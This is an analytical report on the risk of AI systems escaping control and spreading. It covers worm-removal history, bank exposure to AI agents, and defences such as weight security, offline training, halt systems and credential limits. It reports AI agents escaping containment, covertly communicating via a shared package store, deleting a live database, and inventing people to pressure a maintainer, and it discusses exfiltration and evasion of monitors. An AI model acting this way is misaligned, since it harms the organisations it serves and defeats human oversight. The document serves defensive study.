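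Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August. The G20 created the board after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could cross borders. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey asked financial and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Martin linked the warning to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Reuters added in its story on the letter, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models.

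Bailey's concern about shared technology matches the New York Fed's result for service providers. In November, the European Central Bank also warned of rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of outside suppliers in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). If many banks use the same software, a flaw in it gives an intruder a way into all of them. Banks' separate records normally make a false entry hard to sustain, but they offer less protection if the same intruder can reach them all.

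European regulators had still not settled on a response by December. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for regulators to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on large technology companies' poor record of repairing flaws. A day later, the Greek news site iefimerida reported a new ESRB warning about the danger to financial stability.

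These warnings are somewhat credible because the people issuing them can see confidential information about banks. But the warnings are forecasts, and they are mainly about cyberattacks that AI makes easier. Such attacks could happen without any AI system escaping human control.

### AI agents in American bank accounts

Some AI agents already have access to bank accounts, mostly because customers gave it to them. On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks had detected unauthorised agents from other companies. The word "unvetted", used in the headline of the story by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, describes these agents better than "rogue". Customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords so that the agents could do tasks for them. Most banks forbid this, so the agents were unauthorised even though the customers had consented.

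Unnamed sources told Mills about a smaller, more worrying set of cases in which agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. That appearance may be mistaken, because many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. One executive said that their bank struggled to distinguish an agent with a customer's approval from one that had gained access on its own. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The story doesn't describe any stolen money or altered ledgers.

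Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside AI agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks are moving towards read-only access, which budgeting apps already use. This would let an agent see a customer's finances but not change anything, so it couldn't move money by mistake as long as customers stopped handing over their full login details.

Banks are also planning for the "day after" a serious incident, according to Mills's sources, so that they can quickly secure or restore customers' access to their accounts. If agents had been moving money, restoring access would not be enough. A transfer that an agent makes with a customer's login creates matching entries at both banks, so comparing their records would not reveal a problem. Somebody would have to ask the customer what they had wanted, as with the cryptocurrency transfer that one of Claude Code's users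 complained about.

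## Why widely distributed software is hard to remove

If copies of a rogue AI system reached many organisations, responders would have to find every copy, get the authority and technical means to remove them from other people's machines, stop the system from coming back, and work out whether any copies were left. Nobody has had to do this with an AI system, but people have been clearing worms and similar programs off computers since 1988, and they have rarely removed every copy.

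The first large outbreak was one of the easiest to end. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Researchers at several universities analyzed the program and circulated fixes within about a day, and most sites recovered within a week. The worm ran only in memory, so restarting a machine cleared it, and repairing the flaws it used kept it out. Professional administrators, many of whom knew one another, ran most of the machines. But some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so the fixes reached them late.

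### Finding every copy

Even a very good search will probably miss something if there are enough copies. If searchers find each of n copies with probability p, and each result is independent of the others, then

P(all copies found) = pⁿ.

If searchers have a 99.9% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all is about 37%. They would miss one copy on average, and one may be enough to start the spread again.

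The independence assumption is doubtful, because copies tend to escape notice for shared reasons. Suppose searchers are certain to find 998 of the 1,000 copies but have only a 50% chance of finding each of the other two, which are on machines that nobody looks after. The average probability is still 0.999, but the chance of finding everything falls to 25%. A single blind spot could also hide every copy. A search with a 99.9% chance of finding all the copies and a 0.1% chance of finding none would usually succeed, but a failure would leave all 1,000 in place.

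People trying to remove a program may not know how many copies exist. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected machine regularly contacted a changing list of web domains for new instructions. Defenders registered those domains and logged every machine that contacted them, a technique known as sinkholing. This gave them far better data than they could expect from most outbreaks. Even so, *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's report for the US Department of Homeland Security, could only put the total after one year at between 5 and 13 million computers.

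A sinkhole records internet addresses, which do not correspond one-to-one with machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied almost six years of Conficker logs. A German subscriber's address typically changed every 24 hours, so one computer could appear as seven in a week. In India, providers often put many customers behind one address, so many computers could appear as one. Over six weeks in late 2014, the sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses, but the researchers estimated that just under a million machines were infected.

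People whose computers Conficker had infected seldom noticed it. It used little computing power or bandwidth, so their machines did not slow down much.

### Acting on other people's machines

The Conficker Working Group was a volunteer alliance of Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage web domains. Its main achievement was to cut the worm's author off from most of the infected machines. Early versions of Conficker chose 250 domains a day, and the group registered or blocked them before the author could use them. The author responded with a version that would choose from 50,000 a day. In March 2009 the group missed three domains, and the author used them to install the new version on nearly a million machines. This version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, without using a domain.

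Blocking domains did not remove the worm from any computer. Removal was up to the owners, with help from security software and internet providers. Members of the group told the Rendon Group that the removal effort was an "absolute failure", though some thought complete removal had never been realistic.

Defenders limited the damage from the WannaCry worm without access to the infected machines, but largely by luck. In May 2017, the worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, as Guan and colleagues recount. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered domain. He registered the domain to track the worm, not knowing that WannaCry would stop if the domain answered. This prevented most new infections from doing damage, but it did not recover encrypted files or delete existing copies.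 Copies that could not reach the domain kept working, and other people soon released versions without the check.

In court-authorised clean-ups, officials go further and delete the program from computers whose owners have not asked them to. In August 2023, the FBI and its partners took over servers that controlled Qakbot, a program that criminals used to install ransomware and other malicious software. They then used the servers to make infected computers download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

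Not all of the 700,000 computers identified were cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers. Some later accounts confuse the two numbers. SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown*, for example, says the operation freed all 700,000. The uninstaller also left behind any other malicious software that Qakbot had installed. Officials had limited the operation to what Qakbot's operators had put on the machines, which protected owners' privacy but meant that a computer could be free of Qakbot and still have ransomware.

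The removal of PlugX, a spying program, shows how slow the legal process can be. The version that officials removed copies itself onto USB flash drives, and the US government says China paid a hacking group to develop it. In September 2023, researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, took over an abandoned internet address that infected machines still contacted for instructions. The address cost them $7, according to The Record. They expected a few thousand victims, but 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted it each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months.

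Sekoia worked out how to make the PlugX malware delete itself, but the infected machines belonged to other people and were in more than 170 countries. The company therefore let each country's authorities decide whether to remove it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, and ten went ahead.

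In the United States, the FBI first tested the deletion command to make sure it would not disrupt anything else. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, eleven months after Sekoia took over the address. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI did not tell owners beforehand in case the hackers found out and made changes, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

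In its wider campaign, Sekoia sent the deletion command to 5,539 IP addresses, about 6% of the number it had seen on a typical day. IP addresses are a poor measure of infected machines here too, but a large majority of the infections were probably in places where nobody took part in the campaign.

Both clean-ups worked because the infected machines received commands from a server that defenders could take over. Copies of an AI system that each run their own model would not need such a server. Air and colleagues conclude that responders would have to disable every copy. Even if a court authorised the removal, there might be no command to send, so responders would have to go through each machine's owner or hosting company.

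### Keeping it from coming back

Deleting a program from a computer does not fix the flaw that let it in. The Conficker worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month before the worm appeared, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Later versions also spread through weak passwords and USB drives. People who saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning their computer reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in, and one employee's drive could reinfect a whole company.

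PlugX had the same problem. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), a talk by Sekoia's own researchers, said that the simple deletion command did not clean infected flash drives. A second method could clean drives too, but only those plugged in at the time, and it required changing the owner's files. The campaign mostly used the simple command. Aimé and Meslay called the worm's spread "nearly unstoppable". The campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of almost eleven each. Some of the repeat commands may have gone to machines that were reinfected from a drive, but many machines may also have shared an address.

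For an AI system, a backup of an infected server could do what the flash drives did. Restoring the server would restore the model's files along with everything else.

The people behind a program can also resume their attacks after a takedown. In December 2023, less than four months after the Qakbot takedown, Microsoft found a new campaign distributing the program, which SC Media describes as small and aimed at the hospitality industry. Cisco's security research group, Talos, believed that the FBI had reached Qakbot's control servers but not the system its operators used to send malicious emails. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged in an indictment that Qakbot's leader and his associates continued their attacks by other means, such as flooding a company with spam and then tricking its employees.

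Survivors can undo a clean-up that looks nearly perfect. Removing 99.9% of 20,000 copies leaves 20. If those double in number ten times, there are

20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480,

which is more than at the start. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so ten doublings could in theory take only five to ten hours. This would require every copy to find and break into a suitable new machine at once, every time. The Toronto-led worm managed a little over four doublings in a week on its small test network, and at that pace ten would take more than two weeks.

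Unlimited doubling is unrealistic for any worm, because it eventually runs out of machines. The standard model of an epidemic takes this into account:

change in copies per day = (b × s − r) × number of copies.

Here b is the number of new copies that each copy would start per day if every suitable machine were open to it, s is the share of those machines that really are open and not yet infected, and r is the rate at which defenders remove copies. The number of copies falls whenever

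b × s < r.

If each copy could start one new copy every two days and 40% of suitable machines were open, b × s would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Defenders would then have to remove more than 20% of the copies each day. Repairing flaws lowers s, faster clean-up raises r, and disconnecting networks lowers b. The most extreme form of disconnection is shutting down parts of the internet.

Under this condition, defenders do not have to find every copy at once. If they remove copies faster than new ones appear for long enough, the 20 survivors and their descendants eventually die out. If defenders fall behind, the spread rarely dies out by chance. Suppose copies start new ones 1.5 times as fast as defenders remove them. In the version of the model that allows for chance, a single survivor and its descendants have a two-thirds probability of dying out. For all 20 survivors, the probability is (2/3)²⁰, or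 about 3 in 10,000.

If the owners of the 19,980 cleaned machines deleted the program without fixing the vulnerability that let it in, the copies left on the other 20 of the 20,000 machines can infect them all again. Fixing the vulnerability as well would mean those copies had to spread to other machines instead.

Real outbreaks fit the epidemic model loosely. Asghari and colleagues tried epidemic models on the Conficker worm but abandoned them because the basic model assumes constant rates and no reinfection, which was wrong over six years, and because very different values fitted the data equally well in some countries. They instead described the curve, which rose to a peak around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. They attribute the peak to the worm running out of vulnerable machines, since fixes had already been available for well over a year and its author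 had already lost most control of it.

Reinfection seems to have been very common. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that the Conficker worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before. That rate would have produced about 18 million infections in a year, more than the highest estimate of the worm's total size. Owners must have been cleaning or replacing huge numbers of machines while the worm infected others or reinfected the same ones.

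### Knowing when the job is done

The Conficker Working Group had no agreed end date or condition for ending its work. Its members began asking when they could stop in February 2009, within weeks of starting. The organisations that managed national domains wanted to know how long they would have to keep blocking thousands of names a day, and some later withdrew. When the Rendon Group asked members what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. Nobody had started one technical task that would have taken six months, because they did not expect the group to last that long.

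The Conficker worm outlasted most of the effort against it. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over its domains, although its author had long since abandoned it. Asghari and colleagues found that infections in the median country fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to warn owners of infected machines through their internet providers and help them remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on how quickly the Conficker worm declined. Providers may have ignored the warnings because the worm no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some ignored repeated notices and others had their machines reinfected soon after removing the worm.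 In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it ran on, so people with infected machines were slower than average to upgrade.

These leftover infections still posed a risk. About 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus, a more serious program, also had Conficker, or 6% in a stricter day-by-day comparison. A machine that is open to one program is often open to others. Someone new can also take control of an abandoned program, as Sekoia showed when it bought an address for $7. SecurityWeek quotes the company's warning that anyone who took over the address could send any command to the infected machines. Somebody has to keep control of such an address for as long as infected machines still contact it, and the same is true of the domain that stops WannaCry.

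In these cases, defenders at least had a list of infected machines that contacted a fixed address, and they could see whether it was getting shorter. They would have no such list for an AI system whose copies did not report to any fixed address. If reports of new infections stopped, the copies might be gone, or nobody might be looking in the right place.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

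Some limits on detection are mathematical. Fred Cohen, who did much of the early research on computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector labels it safe and does nothing if the detector labels it a virus. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

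*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI. It considers a procedure that would examine any program, decide whether running it would harm people, and stop it if so. A program could be written to run some other program T and then, if T finishes, do something harmful. To decide whether that program is harmful, the procedure would have to determine whether T finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The paper concludes that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because a sufficiently general AI system could run any program.

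Both proofs concern methods that must give the right answer for every possible program. They do not rule out methods that are sometimes wrong or that refuse to run anything they cannot verify. A bank can set its ledger servers to run only programs on an approved list, so they reject an unknown program without deciding whether it is a virus. Cohen also noted that a virus cannot spread between systems that share nothing. Turing's proof assumes no limit on memory or time, but real computers have limited memory and can run programs under a time limit.

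Responders can also avoid the detection problem on a particular machine by wiping it and rebuilding it from trusted copies, because they then don't have to know which of its files were harmful. Hugging Face and OpenAI both rebuilt machines after the July attack. Rebuilding does not help with a machine that nobody suspects, and a list of approved programs can fail if one of them has a flaw that lets an intruder in.

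Conficker lasted because the owners of infected machines did not use the free tools that could detect and remove it, so the proofs also do little to explain its survival.

### Would AI copies be easier to find?

An AI system would be much more conspicuous than Conficker in some ways. A capable model needs chips, memory and a steady supply of power, with a single H100 chip drawing up to 700 watts. Defenders could look for large data transfers and busy chips. They could also look for new programs that run models and for network scanning, as Air and colleagues point out.

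The cost of the chips would make a large outbreak especially hard to miss. Twenty thousand copies of the larger Qwen model that Palisade tested, each running on two H100s, would tie up hardware that rents for $100,000 to $160,000 an hour. The hardware's owners would be paying for that use or losing income because of it. Much of this hardware belongs to cloud companies, which meter its use and can switch off a server in their own building without hacking into it. The people fighting Conficker could not do that to an infected home computer in another country.

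But Air and colleagues doubt that detection would be easy. Most of these signs are routine at companies that work with AI. The copies in their tests also arrived and were set up in different ways, so a search based on one copy might miss another. If the model is public, even finding the exact file is weak evidence, because thousands of people may have downloaded it legitimately.

They also consider speed, comparing the 30 to 60 minutes needed for a new copy with the 10 days that, according to the security firm Mandiant, a typical company takes to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted 10 days would have to start only one more in that time to keep the total steady, and if it started more, the total would grow. However, Mandiant's figure covers all kinds of intrusions, most of which do not take over expensive chips. A company that rents out its chips by the hour might notice within a day, while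 one with idle chips might take months. Even OpenAI took six extra days in July to find every running version of its model on its own computers.

The strongest reason to expect AI copies to be harder to remove is that they can adapt. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built can look for another flaw when owners fix the first. In the epidemic model, it could raise s again after defenders had lowered it.

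Patches did not reliably stop older worms. Conficker and WannaCry both appeared after patches were available, and they spread widely because so many owners had not installed them. Conficker's author also watched the defenders and released new versions within weeks. An AI system might make such changes within hours, on each machine separately, and arresting an author would not stop it. This adaptability would be a serious advantage against well-maintained networks, which older worms mostly could not enter, but would add less on neglected machines, where old flaws stay open for years.

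However, an AI system that found new attacks would still need computers with chips that can run its model. It could break into every computer in an office and still be unable to run its model there. Removal would become harder if capable models became small enough for ordinary home computers. Responders would then have to reach the same kind of owners who ignored the warnings about Conficker, and they could no longer count on a cloud company to notice the computing charges.

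## Preventing escape and limiting the damage one agent can do

Removing an AI system from thousands of other people's machines would be slow and uncertain, so most defences aim to stop it before it spreads that far. Developers try to keep models and their weights on computers they control. Organisations that use agents can limit what each agent can access, and companies that rent out chips can turn away or cut off suspicious customers.

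| Defence | Who applies it | Step it interrupts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, offline environments | Developer | Getting out | Setup errors and unknown flaws |
| Weight security, limits on outgoing data | Developer | Copying | Small files and published weights |
| Central halt | Developer | Getting out, copying | Copies on other people's computers |
| Customer checks, alerts on unusual use | Chip supplier | Copying | Stolen accounts and privately owned chips |
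| Network segmentation, fast patching | Organisation | Copying, reaching data | Shared services and flaws with no fix yet |
| Narrow credentials, separate test systems, second approvals | Organisation | Damaging data | Overly broad access and careless approval |

### Keeping the weights in

To escape fully, a closed model would have to get its own weights off its developer's computers. A common yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. It sets out five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that it would probably stop:

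1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, mostly state agencies
5. those organisations' top-priority operations.

RAND designed the scale with human thieves in mind. A model trying to take its own weights would be most like an insider, because it already runs on the developer's network and may have some of the staff's tools. That suggests at least level 3. But few human insiders could break into a hardened company network in 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test, so a developer of such models probably needs level 4 or 5.

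The size of the weights helps the defender. A developer can cap how fast data leave the machines that hold them, and then

time to copy out = file size ÷ permitted rate.

If outbound traffic is capped at one megabyte per second, sending out one terabyte takes about 11.6 days. Over an uncapped connection of one gigabit per second, it would take a little over two hours. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

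The cap doesn't have to stop a company from serving customers, because text is compact. An English word takes about six bytes, so one megabyte per second is enough for roughly 170,000 words per second. A large provider sends more text than that, as well as images, so real caps may have to be higher.

A cap only gives staff more time to notice a transfer. Suppose they have a 30% chance each day of spotting an unexplained one. The chance that they miss it for 11.6 days is 0.7^11.6, or less than 2%. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model from Palisade's tests would get out in 33 hours under the same cap, and staff would have a 61% chance of missing it. Caps therefore protect the largest models best, and they don't protect weights that a developer has already published.

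### Training without the internet

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI rebuilt the environments where it trains and tests models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described network controls designed so that breaking into one job, or one supporting service, would not by itself give access to the internet. The company also removed shared services that agents might exploit and cut back permanent access rights.

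In September, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering that should have kept it offline, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run instead. By late October, it had ended all internet access for frontier models in training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

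OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) and found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to learn this from a test than from an incident, but the models got through even though OpenAI had strong reasons to build these environments carefully. If a later round of testing found no way out, that would be only moderate evidence that none remained, since the next model might search better.

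Anthropic's incidents in the spring and summer had a simpler cause, a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this a failure of operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better sandbox technology would not have helped if nobody had checked that the internet connection was closed. A tester can check this by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the agent starts.

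Offline training also leaves out released agents, many of which need the web to be useful to customers.

### A halt within 35 seconds

Isolation will sometimes fail, so developers also need to notice and stop a model that gets out. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that starts with detectors that use little computing and inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing and look for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the job. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

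The time that a model stays loose is

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt.

In September, nearly all of OpenAI's delay in responding to a breach came from stopping the run. TechSpot reports that a staff member acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes of the breach, but the automatic shutdown failed and someone eventually had to stop the run by hand.

OpenAI has since built a central system to fix this. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job in which a model runs and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If it had been working in September and staff had used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model would have been loose for about 19 minutes at most. A central list of running jobs would also have sped up the search for other versions of the model in July.

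Control Room is designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. A fault then interrupts research, which is expensive, but does not leave models running without a working off switch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, places these measures in a wider plan that runs from research to public release. Another measure applies in the most obvious cases and needs no human decision. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Because an automatic shutdown failed in September, OpenAI would have to test this one often for it to deserve much trust.

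Thirty-five seconds is fast compared with the 13 hours that agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers, but slower than the nine seconds in which an agent deleted PocketOS's database. That speed also doesn't help while nobody knows that anything is wrong, as when OpenAI's agents used their message board for weeks in May and June.

A halt works only on computers the developer controls. A copy of the weights on a stranger's server would have no connection to Control Room, so it would keep running after the halt order. A halt also does not remove programs that a model has already installed elsewhere, such as the ones agents installed at Hugging Face.

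### Giving each agent less to break

An organisation that uses agents can't rely on the developer to halt an agent in time to save its records, because the damage may take only seconds. But it can limit what the agent is able to do before then.

The natural first step is to give agents narrow, short-lived credentials. A narrow credential allows only the actions that a task needs, and a short-lived one stops working after, say, an hour. If the token at PocketOS had allowed changes only to web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. If the token had expired an hour after its creation, it would probably have stopped working before the agent found it in an unrelated file. But an agent can still misuse a broad credential until it expires.

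Narrow credentials require someone to work out what each task needs. Giving 20 agents one credential for all 20 of a company's databases is easier, but then a single bad mistake can destroy all 20 instead of one. An agent with narrow access can still make errors within its limits, such as posting a false entry to the one ledger it is allowed to change. If an agent only needs to look at records, read-only access removes that risk.

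Test systems should be separate from live ones, so that no credential works in both. An agent may wrongly believe that it is working on a test copy, as the one at PocketOS said it did. With full separation, this mistake would not harm live data because the agent would have no way to reach it.

A system can also require a second person to approve deletions. The system that stores the data has to enforce this rule, because an agent can ignore written instructions, as the agents at PocketOS and Replit did. The rule also has to cover every way of requesting a deletion, which Railway's 48-hour delay did not.

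Approval fails when the person approving doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Grigorev let his agent delete everything listed in a file that he thought covered only duplicates. A request that named the live course platform and showed that one table held almost two million rows might have stopped him, and a colleague who had not spent the evening on the problem might have asked more questions. Organisations should also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, because someone who receives 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

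Network segmentation limits how far an intruder can spread. It means dividing a network into parts and allowing only necessary traffic between them. Suppose a company splits 1,000 machines into ten equal groups, and an intruder that has taken over one group has a 10% chance of getting into each of the others. It would reach

100 + (9 × 100 × 0.10) = 190 machines

on average, compared with all 1,000 if the network were undivided. With a more capable intruder the benefit shrinks. At a 60% chance of crossing each boundary, the average is 640.

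Services shared by every part of the network can undo its division into separate parts. One example is the package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. Login systems and update servers pose a similar problem.

### Checks by suppliers of computing power

A copied model needs chips to run on, and many suitable chips belong to companies that rent them out. These companies can check who a new customer is before giving them access to expensive hardware, for example by verifying an identity document or a means of payment.

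There is a little evidence that even simple checks hinder agents. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and repeatedly failed to get the money for one. This did not end the attack, and a system with stolen funds or a willing human helper would find it easier to get a number. Agents in AISI's exercise invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, so a check that accepts any plausible name would be weak.

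Customer checks don't help if the intruder uses an existing customer's account. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they found exposed credentials for four outside services. Suppliers can look for stolen use as card companies look for fraud, by comparing activity with the customer's usual pattern. Ten pairs of H100 chips, enough for ten copies of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests, would cost $1,200 to $1,920 a day. That extra spending would stand out at a small web firm that normally spends $50 a day, but not at an AI company that spends $100,000, where the company's own staff would have to notice it.

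Suppliers cannot control chips that other companies own, and a customer refused by one supplier can try another with looser rules. Checks are therefore better at slowing a large outbreak and making it visible than at preventing every copy.

### Finding flaws before intruders do

An intruder that can't get a credential needs a software flaw to break in. AI models have become good at finding such flaws, and defenders are trying to use that ability before intruders do.

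The largest effort is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and keeps a public ledger of its findings.

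The ledger has drawn criticism. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings at the start of November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same gap between findings and fixes to a wider audience.

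At a rate of 217 fixes in seven months, clearing the rest would take almost a century, even excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. But the ledger represents the whole project poorly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's argument against Anthropic's published figures and found that only part of the argument held up. The ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and repair quietly. Those repairs could account for most of Glasswing's benefit, though outsiders can't count them.

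The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic puts the share of genuine flaws at 94.2%. VulnCheck points out that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. These figures may not cover the same reports, and a maintainer can accept that a flaw is real without considering it a security problem. The maintainers still had to examine all 34 reports. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it too has a commercial interest in the debate.

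Finding software flaws now takes little effort, but checking and repairing them still takes people's time. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried to save that time by reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Each project received about 16 reports on average, which a small team can handle.

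Even a finished fix may not reach the people who need it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the researcher Roi Nisimi discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's working code but not in the version that users install. Finding such gaps, once very hard, is now very easy. An organisation could therefore install every available update promptly and still be open to an intruder who had read the published fix. Where updates do exist, installing them quickly matters a great deal, because a worm like the Toronto one can turn a new security notice into an attack.

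### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program lacks certain flaws. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement of how a program should behave and a mathematical proof that it does, and a simple program checks every step of the proof. This used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

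Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to patch some of them before the proof could succeed.

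Testing can only sample a program's possible inputs, because there are too many to try. Inputs of just 100 bytes number 256^100, or about 10^241. A proof can cover all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs establish that the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input below 64 megabytes. Memory errors matter because intruders often use them to take over a machine.

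The proofs cover only 239 entry points, the specific places where Google's tests call the libraries, and not every way another program might use them. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, but most servers use other kinds of chip. Even software that never crashes or makes a memory error could credit a payment to the wrong account.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, and they welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. But they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating correctly what the software should do. No proof about Railway's code would have protected PocketOS's data, because the software carried out a request made with a valid token.

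### Could defences hold against far more capable systems?

The case for optimism rests largely on mathematical proofs about software. If a correct proof rules out a type of flaw, even a more intelligent attacker cannot find one. Defenders also have the source code, can search for as long as they like before release, and can choose simpler designs. A ledger server that accepts five kinds of request is far easier to verify than an office network. If AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, the most important systems could become much harder to break into than anything in use today.

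So far, though, the evidence from whole networks points the other way. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in every run, and OpenAI's models escaped the environments that OpenAI had strengthened against them. Experts built both defenses knowing that a capable model would attack, and most companies have neither their skill nor their budget. Proofs also depend on assumptions about hardware and on people who hold valid credentials, and a more capable system would presumably be better at finding a wrong assumption or deceiving an employee.

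OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Defenders could then match attackers in skill, but they might still be slower. An attacking model needs only one flaw and can exploit it immediately, but when a defending model writes a fix, maintainers still have to release it and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Judging by Glasswing's ledger, that can take a long time.

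It seems realistic to harden a limited number of systems very well, such as the machines that store model weights or a bank's core ledger. Hardening every machine with a chip that could run the AI seems unrealistic, and a spreading system could keep running on the unprotected ones.

### How replication left the companies' thresholds

Developers have published policies that require stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under this policy, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

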